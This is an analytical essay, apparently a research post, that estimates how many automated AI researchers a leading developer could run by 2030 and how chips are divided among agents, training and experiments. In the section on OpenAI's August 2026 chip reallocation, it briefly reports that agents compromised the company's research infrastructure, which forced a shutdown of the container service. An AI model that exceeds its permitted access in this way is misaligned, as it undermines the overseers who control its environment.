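The Ultrafast price will double on a date set in advance, so it cannot closely follow the cost of running the chips. The 14-fold gain was for GPT-5.6 Sol and may not apply to this model.

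OpenAI takes 40% off the standard price for background requests that can wait up to eight hours. This suits large sets of independent questions. An agent that makes 100 requests in sequence could wait up to 33 days for the last answer, so the discount is of little use for automated researchers, even slow ones.

### How fast a copy would be compared with a person

Dean treats 230 tokens per second as about 20 times human thinking speed, which assumes that a model needs no more tokens than a person to do the same thinking. The token counts for research tasks suggest that it needs many more. This table divides the speeds above by the tokens per second that a copy needs to keep human pace:

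| Tokens per second | At 100,000 tokens per researcher-hour | At 1 million | At 10 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| 45 | 1.6 times human pace | 0.16 | 0.02 |
| 230 | 8 | 0.8 | 0.08 |
| 750 | 27 | 2.7 | 0.27 |
| 1,350 | 49 | 4.9 | 0.49 |

At a million tokens per researcher-hour, a copy running at an ordinary commercial speed of 45 tokens per second would take more than six hours to do an hour of human work. To match one person, the developer would have to divide the work among about six such copies, so the 160,000 human-pace copies in the opening example would become about a million slow ones. Splitting the work this way suits research that divides easily into parts. If one copy has to think through a whole problem, it would need to run at 280 tokens per second to keep up with a person, which is more than the fast modes guarantee.

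### What speed is worth in research

Serial speed matters most when each step depends on the one before. An agent looking for the cause of a bug has to see the result of one test before choosing the next, so a hundred agents cannot divide the search among themselves. Faster copies also reach results sooner, which lets others build on them, and a smaller team of faster copies is less likely to duplicate work. Dean guessed that developers in 2027 would value speed and the number of copies about equally, and would shift somewhat towards speed in 2028 as extra copies became less useful.

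Faster copies can also reduce the time chips sit idle waiting for a decision. OpenAI uses Ultrafast to investigate failures in its systems while they are still happening. It reads logs and recent code changes to find the cause. If a fault stops a training run on 100,000 H100s, each hour of investigation wastes $200,000 of chip time at $2 per H100-hour. Paying six times the usual price for the agent's tokens would cost little by comparison.

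But faster thought does nothing to speed up an experiment that is already running. If a copy spends a fraction w of its time waiting and writes k times as fast as before, it finishes its work sooner by a factor of:

**Overall speed-up = 1 ÷ (w + (1 − w) ÷ k)**

Suppose a project takes ten hours, with five hours of thinking and writing code and five hours waiting for experiments:

| Speed of thought | Thinking | Waiting | Total | Overall speed-up |
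|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 5 hours | 5 hours | 10 hours | 1 |
| 2.5 times faster | 2 hours | 5 hours | 7 hours | 1.4 |
| 10 times faster | 0.5 hours | 5 hours | 5.5 hours | 1.8 |
| Instant | 0 hours | 5 hours | 5 hours | 2 |

Even instant thought would only double the speed of this project, because waiting takes up half the time. Thinking ten times faster would make the project only 1.1 times as fast if waiting took up 90% of the time, and 5.3 times as fast if waiting took up 10%.

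The chips don't have to sit idle while a copy waits. At ten times the normal speed, each copy in the example writes for half an hour out of every 5.5 hours, so the capacity for one continuously writing copy can serve 11 copies in turn, if the system can store their contexts. But if tenfold speed cuts the yield to a third, as in the opening example, the developer completes only a third as many projects a day, and each project finishes 1.8 times as fast rather than ten times as fast.

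How long a researcher waits for results depends on the experiment. OpenAI reports that its researchers commonly run a batch of experiments overnight and look at the results in the morning, and that with Ultrafast they are beginning to complete several rounds in a working day, though it gives no figures. A gain that large is plausible when agents spend most of the night writing code, searching for information and analysing data. If a model has to train for eight hours before anyone can judge a new method, the researcher will still have to wait until morning.

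A developer can also use different speeds for different parts of the work. OpenAI lets customers choose fast mode for each request, so an agent could use it for a diagnosis that is holding up other work and return to the standard speed for routine coding. When Anthropic launched a fast mode, it recommended the standard speed for long autonomous runs, which would make up much of an automated researcher's work.

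## How many copies in 2030

At the end of 2030, a leading developer could run about 2.7 million automated researchers, each working around the clock at human pace. This is a middle estimate, and it assumes that a model able to do the whole job exists by then. The plausible range is about 100,000 to 50 million.

### Three cases for one developer

In the middle case, the developer has 170 million H100e and uses 6% of them, or 10.2 million, for automated researchers. The model takes ten times as much chip time per token as Kimi K2.6, so at 25,000 tokens of context each H100e generates 75 tokens per second instead of 750, for a total of 765 million tokens per second. If an hour of research takes a million tokens, one copy needs 280 tokens per second, so the chips can run 2.7 million copies.

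| | Low | Middle | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer's chips, H100e | 56 million | 170 million | 420 million |
| Automation share | 3% | 6% | 10% |
| Chips running researchers, H100e | 1.7 million | 10.2 million | 42 million |
| Tokens per second per H100e | 25 | 75 | 200 |
| Total tokens per second | 42 million | 765 million | 8.4 billion |
| Tokens per researcher-hour | 2 million | 1 million | 500,000 |
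| Tokens per second for one copy | 560 | 280 | 140 |
| **Copies at human pace** | **75,000** | **2.7 million** | **60 million** |
| Equivalent workers, 40 hours a week | 315,000 | 11.5 million | 250 million |
| Copies at ten times human pace | 2,500 | 91,000 | 2 million |

The low case assumes a yield of 25 tokens per second per H100e, which is reasonable for a model about as large as Kimi K3 working in long sessions. Kimi K3 produced 10 to 16 under those conditions in August 2026, so reaching 25 by 2030 would take only a modest improvement. The high case assumes roughly the yield that GPT-5.5's price suggests for that model at 25,000 tokens of context. The automation shares of 3% and 10% are guesses on either side of Dean's 6%.

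The middle case assumes that each copy uses 3.7 H100e, which is optimistic compared with current spending. OpenAI's researchers' spending on agents in October 2026 implied that about 110 H100e do the work of one person. At that rate, the 10.2 million H100e would run only 93,000 copies. The middle case therefore requires developers to get about 30 times as much research out of each H100e by 2030, which means improving roughly 2.3-fold a year. Better memory, models that need less compute and more efficient use of agents could all contribute.

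The last row of the table assumes that running copies ten times faster cuts the yield to a third, as in the opening example. A rule of thumb from the researcher Jacob Steinhardt gives nearly the same loss. Under this rule, a developer can replace k³ copies with one that runs k² times as fast. For a tenfold gain in speed, k is about 3.2, so one fast copy replaces about 32 slow ones but does the work of only ten. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI employee, used the rule in *From AGI to Superintelligence*, a chapter of *Situational Awareness* (2024).

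In the middle case, the 91,000 copies running at ten times human speed do as much work as 910,000 at human speed. But each would have to write 2,800 tokens per second, nearly three times as fast as Kimi K2.6 runs on Cerebras chips. Tenfold speed is more realistic if research takes fewer tokens. At 340,000 tokens per researcher-hour, each copy would need about 940 tokens per second. Cerebras chips already run Kimi K2.6 that fast, but not yet a model that costs ten times as much to run.

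### Which inputs matter most

The next table changes one input at a time and keeps the others at their middle values:

| Input | Range | Fewest copies | Most copies | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tokens per researcher-hour | 10 million to 100,000 | 270,000 | 27 million | 100 |
| Model size, as cost per token | 30 times Kimi K2.6 to the same as Kimi K2.6 | 910,000 | 27 million | 30 |
| Context length | over 100,000 tokens to 8,000 | 460,000 | 9.1 million | 20 |
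| Automation share | 2% to 20% | 910,000 | 9.1 million | 10 |
| Chip growth | 2 to 3 times a year | 900,000 | 6.8 million | 7.5 |

The estimate depends most on how many tokens an hour of research takes, which is also the input analysts know least about. It affects the estimate 13 times as much as whether the number of chips doubles or triples every year. Measuring how many tokens agents use on real research projects would therefore narrow the estimate far more than a better forecast of chip supply would.

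The figure for long contexts assumes that yield falls sixfold, as it did for DeepSeek V4 Pro between requests of 27,000 tokens and long coding sessions when stored context was reused. Without reuse, Epoch AI's calculation implies a drop of more than twelvefold, which would reduce the middle case to about 220,000 copies.

The automation share differs from the other inputs because the developer chooses it. Dean estimated that OpenAI used 1% of its chips to automate research in 2024, and expected a leading developer to use 3% in 2025, 4% in 2026 and 6% in 2027. A share of 20% would be a large increase, but less than half of the 44% that Epoch AI estimates OpenAI used for all inference in 2025. A developer could raise its share within days if its other work could wait, whereas adding chips takes months or years.

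### Why the extremes should not be multiplied

If all five inputs took their worst values at once, the developer could run only about 1,700 copies. If they all took their best values, it could run 7.5 billion, or 4.5 million times as many. Neither outcome is realistic. If each input independently has a 5% chance of being worse than its range, the chance that all five are is about one in three million.

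For independent inputs, a better approximation combines the factors by which each one could raise or lower the count:

**log(combined factor) = √(log(factor 1)² + log(factor 2)² + …)**

The five inputs could raise the middle estimate by factors of 10, 10, 3.3, 3.3 and 2.5. The formula combines these into a factor of 44, whereas multiplying them would give about 2,700. The inputs could lower the estimate by factors of 10, 3, 6, 3 and 3, which combine to 33. The range is therefore about 80,000 to 120 million copies. If each input's range has a 90% chance of containing the true value, this range has roughly the same chance.

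The inputs are not entirely independent, however. A larger model uses more compute per token but often needs fewer tokens to do the same work, because it makes fewer mistakes. A model that needs very little compute per token and very few tokens is therefore less likely than the formula implies, as is one that needs a lot of both. With a correlation of −0.5 between compute per token and the number of tokens needed, the range narrows to about 120,000 to 55 million. The correlation and some of the input ranges are guesses, so the estimate can't be more precise than "100,000 to 50 million".

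The low case in the first table is slightly below this range, and the high case is slightly above it. Both use the extreme values for chips but more moderate ones for everything else.

A 450-fold range is wide, but Epoch AI's 90% interval for the number of OpenAI's digital workers in 2025 is wider, at about 750-fold, even though Epoch had a fairly good estimate of the chips.

### Earlier estimates in the same units

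Published estimates range from hundreds of thousands of copies to 100 million. Most of the spread comes from different assumptions about how many tokens equal an hour of human work.

In 2023, Tom Davidson, then a researcher at the funder Open Philanthropy, estimated that OpenAI could run about 300,000 copies of GPT-4 on the chips that had trained it. He gave the figure in a Future of Life Institute podcast, *Tom Davidson on How Quickly AI Could Automate the Economy* (2023). The essay *Counting AGIs* traces the calculation to a footnote in his post on the blog *Planned Obsolescence*. Davidson divided GPT-4's training compute, about 3 × 10^25 operations, by an assumed training time of 115 days, which gives 3 × 10^18 operations per second. At 10^12 operations per token, the chips could process 3 million tokens per second, enough to run 300,000 copies at ten tokens per second each.

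Ten tokens per second is 36,000 an hour. At a million tokens per researcher-hour, the same chips would support about 11,000 copies, and fewer still if the model only reads many of those tokens. Davidson also assumed that each model would have ten times as many weights as the last, and so expected the number of copies to grow tenfold with each generation, to 3 million for GPT-5 and 30 million for GPT-6. But Epoch AI estimates that GPT-5 uses fewer weights per token than the 500 billion Davidson assumed for GPT-4.

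In 2024, Aschenbrenner projected perhaps 100 million "human-researcher-equivalents" for about 2027. He assumed tens of millions of chips equal to Nvidia's A100, the H100's predecessor, each renting for $1 an hour. At GPT-4 Turbo's price at the time, $0.03 per thousand tokens, a dollar bought about 33,000 tokens, so the fleet could produce roughly a trillion tokens an hour. He assumed that a person thinks at 100 tokens per minute, or 6,000 an hour, which gave about 200 million equivalents. He then set aside half the chips for experiments, which left 100 million.

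The hardware assumptions in this calculation were reasonable. A trillion tokens an hour implies about 30 million A100s, or roughly 10 million H100e, and OpenAI may have twice that by the end of 2027. That works out to about 30 tokens per second per H100e, which is lower than in the middle case for 2030. Almost all of the difference in the number of copies comes from the assumption that an hour of research takes 6,000 tokens. If it takes a million tokens, half of Aschenbrenner's fleet would run about 500,000 copies.

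The total for *AI 2027* depends on whether one uses its summary or its detailed table. The million fast copies in Dean's summary amount to 50 million human-equivalents, each thinking ten words per second, or about 48,000 tokens an hour. If an hour of a researcher's work takes a million tokens, the summary's copies would do the work of 2.4 million researchers at human pace, and the detailed table's copies would do the work of 920,000.

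| Estimate | Published total | Tokens per second | Tokens per human hour | Copies at 1 million tokens per researcher-hour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Davidson, GPT-4 in 2023 | 300,000 | 3 million | 36,000 | 11,000 |
| Aschenbrenner, about 2027 | 100 million | 140 million | 6,000 | 500,000 |
| Dean, end of 2027, table | 600,000 fast copies | 260 million | 48,000 | 920,000 |
| Dean, end of 2027, summary | 1 million fast copies | 670 million | 48,000 | 2.4 million |
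| Middle case, end of 2030 | 2.7 million | 765 million | 1 million | 2.7 million |

The headline numbers in the two forecasts for 2027 differ by a factor of a hundred, but the forecasts differ by a factor of only two to five when they use the same token assumption. Dean's summary has a tenth as many chips running researchers as the middle case, but it reaches a similar result because it assumes that each H100e produces nine times as many tokens.

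Epoch AI's estimate of 7 million digital workers, equivalent to 2.3 million copies running continuously, is also close to the middle case. The middle case has 21 times as many chips as Epoch AI's estimate, but each chip produces about a sixth as many tokens, and each hour of research takes three times as many tokens.

The more recent *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) estimates that the compute of a single frontier developer in 2026 could already sustain the equivalent of at least millions of top human researchers, assuming that models reach expert level at running costs similar to today's. The middle case's inputs give a similar number if a developer uses all its chips. The 7 million H100e that OpenAI may have at the end of 2026 would run 1.9 million copies, equivalent to 7.9 million people working 40 hours a week. With 6%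 of the chips, the total falls to about 470,000 people.

### How fast the number could grow

*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), by William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse, estimates that inference compute grows about 2.5-fold a year and inference efficiency improves about 10-fold, so the number of AI researchers (the "AI population") could grow 25-fold a year. Improvements made after a model's main training, such as better prompting and use of tools, might triple that to 75-fold.

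Multiplying the first two factors makes sense in principle, because a developer with 2.5 times as much compute could run 25 times as many copies if each copy needed a tenth as much compute. This holds only if the developer keeps the model's ability fixed, gives the same share of its inference compute to research and uses all the extra compute for more copies. MacAskill and Moorhouse state these assumptions.

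The tenfold efficiency gain is less secure. It comes from the price of matching GPT-3.5 on MMLU, a test of multiple-choice questions across many subjects. The price fell from $20 per million tokens in late 2022 to about $0.04, a 500-fold drop in under three years. But the cheaper model, Llama 3.1 8B, has only 22 times fewer weights. The remaining factor of 23 must come from things like cheaper hardware, better use of the chips and lower profit margins. The growth in inference compute already includes better hardware, so multiplying it by the efficiency gain counts better hardware twice. MacAskill and Moorhouse note that each dollar buys about 1.35 times as much computing every year. Dividing by 1.35 reduces the efficiency gain to 7.4 times a year and growth in the population to about 18 times. Correcting for lower profit margins would reduce both further.

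A small model that matches an older one on multiple-choice questions may also fall well short of it on a month of research. In its theoretical argument for the tenfold rate, the paper equates a doubling of effective training compute (computing adjusted for better algorithms) with a halving of the compute needed to run a model of fixed ability. But according to a footnote to the same passage, halving the compute needed by using a smaller model takes four times as much effective training compute. Effective training compute was growing about tenfold a year, so by the footnote's rule efficiency would improve only 3.2-fold a year and the population would grow about eightfold.

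A count of copies should not include ability as a third factor. Developers can use an advance in training to run an equally capable model with less compute or a more capable model with the same compute, but they cannot use the whole gain for both. MacAskill and Moorhouse recognise this trade-off, and argue that developers would choose smarter models when those are worth more than extra copies. That is a reason to expect more research, but it does not raise the number of copies. The extra factor of three is also doubtful because, as they point out, many of the improvements after training work by using more inference. A model that reasons for longer may solve harder problems, but the same chips can then run fewer copies of it.

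*Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) mathematically models efficiency, the output a unit of compute produces on tasks AI can do, separately from capability, the share of research tasks AI can do at all. Better technology raises both, but their effects differ. Suppose people still have to do 2% of the work and every project needs all its tasks in fixed proportions. The human staff can then support at most 50 times as much research as when they did all the work, even if they do nothing else. Doubling the number of copies would not change that limit, but halving the human share would double it.

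The growth in the number of copies therefore depends largely on what the developer does with its gains:

| Use of the gains | Growth in chips per year | Change in copies per chip | Growth in copies per year | Time to grow 100-fold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ever larger models | 2.5 times | ÷ 1.6 | 1.6 times | 10 years |
| The same model | 2.5 times | none | 2.5 times | 5 years |
| Same ability, by the footnote's rule | 2.5 times | × 3.2 | 8 times | 2.2 years |
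| Same ability, by price without hardware | 2.5 times | × 7.4 | 18 times | 1.6 years |
| Same ability, as published | 2.5 times | × 10 | 25 times | 1.4 years |

The first row follows the Chinchilla rule, under which a developer with 2.5 times as much compute trains a model with 1.6 times as many weights. Real developers do some of each, using smaller models for routine work and the largest for the hardest problems. In Dean's forecast for 2027, the total output of the copies grows 3.7-fold in three quarters, or nearly sixfold a year, as the developer adds chips and the model shrinks from 10 trillion weights to 2 trillion.

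These rates could change the estimate for 2030 if the first automated researcher arrives early. OpenAI's target is March 2028. If a developer had such a system at the end of that year and worked only on reducing the compute it needs, gains of 3.2-fold a year would multiply the copies per chip by about ten by the end of 2030. The middle case doesn't include this head start, because it assumes that the developer is running a model that needs a lot of compute at the end of 2030.

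Growth could also speed up if the copies improve their own efficiency. Chan and colleagues calculate that the current pace of efficiency improvements would expand the automated workforce 100-fold "over months or years". At the rates above, efficiency alone would take two to four years to do that, so an expansion within months would require much faster progress. MacAskill and Moorhouse also consider a slower path for the decade after AI matches human research effort. In that scenario, training runs stop growing, but each year inference compute doubles and efficiency improves 2.5-fold, so AI research effort still grows fivefold.

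### Compared with the number of human researchers

Chan and colleagues, who include senior staff of OpenAI and Anthropic, put the number of researchers at frontier AI companies in the thousands. Epoch AI estimates that these companies employed about 10,000 people in all jobs in 2025. Even compared with that larger group, the low case would supply the working hours of 31 times as many people, and the middle case 1,150 times as many.

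In the middle case, automated researchers would provide more labour than those 10,000 employees unless an hour of research took more than a billion tokens. Even if each copy needed 110 H100e, as OpenAI's spending in 2026 implies, the developer would get as many hours of work as about 390,000 people provide. If automated researchers can do the whole job, the conclusion that they would greatly outnumber human ones is therefore much more certain than any particular count.

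In the middle case, there would also be slightly more copies than there are human researchers in the world, whom MacAskill and Moorhouse put at roughly ten million across all fields. But the copies would all work for one company and share its chips for experiments, while human researchers work on different problems with their own laboratories and equipment.

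## Whether research agents and training runs can use the same chips

Most AI chips can both train models and run them, so most of the 10.2 million H100e that run research agents in the middle case could train models instead. Anthropic trains and runs Claude on Amazon's Trainium, Google's TPUs and Nvidia's GPUs, according to *Higher usage limits for Claude and a compute deal with SpaceX*. In some reinforcement learning systems, every chip switches from running the model to training it and back at each step. *CTRL* (2026) found that switching took 1% of each step's time on H100s when the model wrote long answers, and 21% on consumer graphics cards when it wrote short ones.

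### What each job needs from a chip

Training depends on arithmetic and fast links between chips. The chips process many tokens together, which keeps their arithmetic units busy. They must also store the corrections to the weights and running averages of past corrections, which can take several times as much memory as the weights. At each step, all the chips must combine their corrections before any can continue.

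An agent spends much of its chip time in decode, which depends on memory bandwidth, and it also needs memory capacity to store its context. Only the chips that share one copy of the model have to exchange data quickly, and these often fit in a single rack.

In April 2026, Google announced separate TPUs for the two jobs. Gupta and Mugazambi (2026), in *Inside the eighth-generation TPU*, give these specifications:

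| | TPU 8t, for training | TPU 8i, for inference |
|---|---|---|
| Peak 4-bit operations per second | 12.6 quadrillion | 10.1 quadrillion |
| High-bandwidth memory | 216 GB | 288 GB |
| Memory bandwidth | 6.5 TB per second | 8.6 TB per second |
| Memory on the chip itself | 128 MB | 384 MB |
| Largest group of directly linked chips | 9,600 | 1,152 |

The training chip can do 25% more arithmetic per second than the inference chip, which has 32% more memory bandwidth. If arithmetic alone limited training, the inference chip would train at 80% of the training chip's speed. If bandwidth alone limited decode, the training chip would generate tokens at 76% of the inference chip's speed. These losses are modest for chips designed for different jobs. Vahdat writes in *Our eighth generation TPUs* that both chips can run various workloads.

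The chips differ more in their networks. Both have links of 19.2 terabits per second, but the training chips form a grid that suits exchanges between neighbours. In a grid of 1,024 chips, a message may need 16 hops, compared with at most seven in the inference chip's network. The shorter routes help sparse models, in which any chip may need to send a token to any other. A very large training run on the inference chips would have to span many small groups of chips.

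### Chips that cannot easily switch

A cluster that mixes generations of chips is better suited to inference than to a single large training run, because in training the fast chips have to wait at every step for the slow ones. xAI built Colossus 1, which Anthropic now rents, from about 150,000 H100s, 50,000 H200s and 20,000 GB200s. An analysis by the investment bank Mirae Asset Securities, cited in Tom's Hardware's *Musk's Colossus 1 AI supercomputer's inefficient mixed-architecture design*, suggests that this mixture is one reason xAI gave the cluster up.

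The difference in speed is probably only a small part of the explanation. An H200 does arithmetic as fast as an H100, and a GB200 counts as about 2.4 H100e. If every GB200 had to slow to the speed of an H100, the cluster would lose about a ninth of its capacity. A developer could also avoid that loss by training on the H100s and H200s and using the GB200s for something else.

xAI's model FLOP utilisation, the share of its chips' peak arithmetic that goes into the model's own calculations, was 11%, according to Baxtel. Competitors reportedly reach about 40%, so xAI got roughly a quarter as much training from each chip as they did. Tom's Hardware described the other 89% of xAI's computing power as wasted, but the figure does not mean that 89% of the chips were idle.

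Distance between sites also matters more for training than for running a model, because training sites have to exchange corrections constantly. Even so, Epoch AI's *What will AI look like in 2030?* reports that developers have begun to spread frontier training runs over several data centres. A remote site that only runs the model needs just a copy of the weights. Kimi K2.6's 500 GB of weights would take 20 seconds to send over a 200-gigabit link and nearly seven minutes over a 10-gigabit link.

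Older chips may be a poor fit for both training and running agents. In SemiAnalysis' test at high speed, an H200 ran Kimi K3 about 170 times slower than a GB300. This could be a problem for a developer that plans to train on its newest chips and give the rest to agents. Old chips are more useful for small models and small experiments.

A chip that cannot be used for training can still free up other chips for it by taking over the work of serving users. Anthropic said the capacity at Colossus 1 would go to Claude's subscribers. If Anthropic would otherwise have served some of those subscribers on Trainium chips or TPUs, it can now use those chips for training or research agents.

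### Training that consists mostly of inference

Running research agents is inference, and so is much of reinforcement learning, because a model has to generate attempts at a task before it can learn from them. Generating these attempts takes most of the training time. In *History Rhymes* (2025), He, Li and colleagues trained models that could write up to 16,000 tokens per answer. Generation took 84% of the time for a coding model and 91% for a mathematics model. With limits of 32,000 tokens or more, it took over 95%.

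Other measurements are lower. In one task in *RollPacker* (2025), generation took 71% of the time and updating the weights took 22%. The other 7% went to scoring the answers with a second model, which is also inference. *ROSE* (Gao, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) puts generation at over 70% for agents that act in simulated environments. In *CTRL*'s main example, updating the weights and switching between jobs take 44% of each step, which leaves 56% for generation. *PEARL* (2026) measured 81.8% for a coding agent, even though generation had four times as many chips as the weight updates.

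The models whose size these works report have 8 to 32 billion weights, so the shares could be different at the frontier. Training methods are also changing. *psRL* (2026) argues that speeding up generation alone is no longer enough, because newer methods let an attempt branch or cut it into many overlapping samples.

These are shares of time. Generation accounts for only about a quarter of the arithmetic, because training on a token takes about three times as many operations as generating it. If generation takes 80% of the time, the chips do one-twelfth as many operations per second while generating as they do while updating the weights. Part of the difference comes from limited memory bandwidth and part from waiting for the slowest attempts to finish.

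Because of this waiting, extra chips speed up generation less than proportionally. *Fast LLM Post-training via Decoupled and Fastest-of-N Speculation* (2025) reports that generation takes 70–80% of training time. Halving generation time would make training 1.5 to 1.7 times as fast, but doubling the chips for generation made training only 1.2 to 1.3 times as fast. A run that already has the doubled number of generation chips could therefore give half of them to research agents and take only 20–30% longer.

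Generation could soon use most of the compute that developers count as training. Dean expected post-training, which is largely reinforcement learning, to take 60% of the compute for training runs in 2026 and 95% by the end of 2027. If generation takes 70% of post-training compute, it would account for 42% of training compute in 2026 and about two thirds at the end of 2027.

This makes it harder to separate agents from training by giving each its own chips. In Dean's breakdown for late 2027, serving customers, generating synthetic data, running research agents and monitoring take 45% of the developer's chips. Generation within training runs would add about 13%, bringing inference's total share to 58%. As long as fewer than 58% of the chips are suitable only for inference, each additional agent pushes some other inference onto chips that could otherwise be updating weights.

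The agents' work can also become training data. *SAIL* (2026) describes a system for training scientific agents in which every request to the model passes through a gateway that records the details needed for training. The system then adds feedback on how the task went. A developer could record agents doing real research in the same way and get both a result and a training example from the same tokens.

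But real research would be an inefficient source of training examples. A common training method generates a group of answers to the same question, usually 16 in the production system He and colleagues describe, and rewards the ones that score better than the others. An agent doing real work usually makes one attempt at each problem, and it may take weeks to find out whether the idea was good, by which time the developer will have changed the model.

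### OpenAI's reallocation in August 2026

A security restriction at OpenAI provides some evidence of how quickly chips can move between uses. On August 7, the company had preliminary evidence that its Astra models might have critical cyber capabilities, and it restricted work on them to more secure research environments. OpenAI reported that over the following week, in the reinforcement learning workloads it analysed, the number of chips allocated to Astra-class models fell by 59.2%, while the number allocated to other models rose by 17.2%. The increase offset about 85% of the fall.

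These percentages also show how large the two groups were. If Astra-class models had A chips and other models had B:

**0.172 × B = 0.85 × 0.592 × A**

B was therefore about 2.9 times A, and Astra-class models had about a quarter of the chips before the restriction. The total fell by only about 2%. OpenAI also heard from researchers who had found other uses for chips they could no longer use on Astra.

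The data covers only reinforcement learning, so it shows chips moving from one class of models to another, not from training to research agents. The move may have been particularly easy because the other models could use the same software and probably many of the same tasks. Without a comparison group, we also can't tell whether work on other models would have grown that week anyway. OpenAI did not report whether the replacement work was as valuable as the work it replaced.

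Events a few weeks earlier show that chips are not always what limits this kind of work. On July 20, after discovering that agents had compromised its research infrastructure, OpenAI temporarily shut down the container service that training depended on. It restored the service with tighter restrictions, and compute for reinforcement learning then fell sharply while teams adapted their work. This time the restrictions affected all reinforcement learning, so moving chips to another model could not make up for them. Research agents also need somewhere to run code, so more chips would not help them if the container service were the bottleneck.

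### Whether inference chips remove the competition

Dean expected research agents to run mostly on specialised inference chips, which could in principle leave the other chips free for training. OpenAI plans to start installing its own inference chip, Jalapeño, by the end of 2026. Axios' *OpenAI says its Jalapeño chip offers spicy performance* (2026) notes that the company did not design it for training.

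Chips of this kind can produce more tokens from the same power. OpenAI's *Jalapeño's first results show industry-leading speed and efficiency in AI inference* (2026) compares the chip with Nvidia's GB300 on Kimi K2.5. At peak output, Jalapeño produced about 1.5 times as many tokens per watt, based on the chips' power ratings. The advantage was far larger for fast copies. At 182 tokens per second per user, the highest speed the GB300 reached, Jalapeño produced 56 times as many tokens per watt.

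Suppose a developer has 1,000 megawatts of power and its agents would need 600 megawatts of GB300s. Jalapeño chips could do the same work with 400 megawatts, which would leave an extra 200 for training. The agents would still be using 400 megawatts that could have powered training chips, so specialised chips reduce the power that agents take from training but don't eliminate it. Vahdat describes power as a binding constraint in today's data centres, alongside the supply of chips.

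Inference chips also need many of the same parts and factories as training chips. According to TechInsights' *OpenAI Jalapeño*, TSMC makes this inference chip with its 3-nanometre process, which Dean expected Nvidia to use for Rubin. Tom's Hardware reported that the chip has a very large processor and high-bandwidth memory, whereas many other inference chips use cheaper memory. In 2025, Tom's Hardware reported that Nvidia and AMD had taken much of TSMC's near-term packaging capacity and that memory suppliers were giving priority to existing customers. If memory is the bottleneck, a developer that orders more inference chips may get fewer training chips.

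Agents and training runs therefore compete for resources when a developer orders chips, rather than after the chips are installed. A Jalapeño chip in a data centre in 2028 cannot take over a large training run, so using it for agents takes no compute from that run. But the developer must decide long before then how much of its money, memory supply and power to put into such chips. If experiments turn out to be worth more than extra agents, it cannot correct the mistake until new chips arrive. Dean expected the share of compute for experiments to rise from 6% in 2026 to 35% in late 2027, and a developer that had bought mostly inference chips would struggle to make that change.

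Companies that are unsure of their future needs have a reason to buy some chips that can do both training and inference, even if those chips are less efficient at each. OpenAI plans to keep installing chips from Nvidia and other suppliers for both.

Research agents and training can also compete for inference chips that are already installed. Gupta and Mugazambi describe Google's TPU 8i as optimised for post-training as well as for serving. It can generate the attempts that reinforcement learning needs, so a developer still has to choose between running research agents on it and using it for that part of a training run.

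Budgets could grow enough to pay for both. Epoch AI argues that more spending on inference is unlikely to slow the growth of training, because better models can do more valuable work for customers, which justifies further training. The argument is weaker for research agents, which bring in no revenue while they work and pay for themselves only if their research leads to better models or lower costs.

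### Chips that would otherwise be idle

Research agents take little computing power from training if they run on chips that would otherwise be idle. Developers need enough chips to serve customers during the busiest hours, so many of those chips are used less at night. In early 2025, the Chinese developer DeepSeek used all the computers in its inference system to serve customers during the day and moved some of them to research and training at night, according to a company description reproduced in Atlas Cloud's *Cross-Node Expert Parallelism*.

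Gao and colleagues found that the busiest minute in a 24-hour record of requests to Microsoft's services had 1.7 times the average traffic. A developer with just enough chips for that minute would leave 41% of their capacity unused on average. If it used 13% of its chips to serve customers, as in Dean's forecast for late 2027, the unused capacity would equal 5.4% of all its chips, nearly as much as the 6% Dean expected research agents to use.

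Collecting that capacity is harder than the average suggests. *ModelLess* (Shi, Wu and colleagues, 2026) studied 1,100 chips that served rarely used models at Ant Group, a Chinese technology company. It calculated that other work could use the chips about 38% of the time if a sleeping model could wake within five seconds, but less than 8% of the time if the model had to restart from disk, which takes four minutes. Half of the idle periods lasted about a minute or less, but those longer than an hour made up 59% of the idle time.

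The 38% is an upper limit that ignores several practical constraints, and a leading developer's most popular models are probably much busier. Research agents would still suit such gaps, because no customer is waiting for their answers, but they would need to save their work when interrupted. In a four-hour test, Shi and colleagues found that pausing low-priority requests and resuming them later produced 22% more tokens than cancelling and restarting them.

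A chip with low utilisation may still lack room for some kinds of work. When Gao and colleagues replayed a day of real requests on eight chips, the chips used an average of 18.9% of their computing capacity. But memory bandwidth usually limits decode, so adding an agent that also spends its time in decode would slow both jobs. Weight updates or the reading of long prompts could use more of the spare computing capacity.

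Training runs also leave chips idle. He et al. found that more than 46% of the chip capacity in a leading reinforcement learning system went unused, partly because chips that finished early had to wait for the longest answers. Better scheduling can recover much of this idle capacity for training itself. *CTRL* found that four H100s were active 83% of the time when separate groups of chips handled generation and weight updates, and 96% of the time when every chip did both. The system in *TIDE* (2026) starts updating weights on idle chips before the last attempts have finished.

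As scheduling improves, training runs will leave fewer gaps for agents to fill. Chips meant for customers have more spare capacity while those customers are asleep, but reinforcement learning and experiments can use it too, so running agents on these chips at night may still displace other research.

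## How many chips it pays to give to research agents

A developer should add copies until the next chip would produce at least as much progress if used for experiments or training instead. The evidence is thin, but it suggests that this point lies between about 2% and 20% of the developer's chips. Copies supply ideas, code and analysis, but the developer also needs experiments to find out which ideas work and training runs to turn the results into a better model.

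The right number of chips depends mostly on how well extra research labour can make up for fewer experiments. Economists measure this with the elasticity of substitution, written σ. If σ is 0, each agent needs a fixed amount of experiment compute and is useless without it. If σ is between 0 and 1, labour and experiments are complements, so when one becomes plentiful, the other limits progress. If σ is above 1, they are substitutes, and careful thought can replace many experiments.

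### The best split between copies and experiments

Suppose a developer uses E chips for experiments and C chips for copies, and each chip can run a copies. A common way to model research output is:

**Research = [α × E^((σ−1)/σ) + (1−α) × (a × C)^((σ−1)/σ)]^(σ/(σ−1))**

Here α, between 0 and 1, is the weight on experiments. One more chip for experiments raises research in proportion to α × E^(−1/σ). One more chip for copies raises it in proportion to (1−α) × a^((σ−1)/σ) × C^(−1/σ). At the best split the two are equal, which gives:

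**C ÷ E = ((1−α) ÷ α)^σ × a^(σ−1)**

Nobody has measured α. Dean's forecast for late 2027, with 6% of chips running copies and 35% running experiments, offers a starting point. If that split is the best one at the time, and copies then become ten times cheaper to run, the same 41% of chips should go to:

| σ | Copies | Experiments | Growth in the number of copies |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.7% | 40.3% | 1.2 times |
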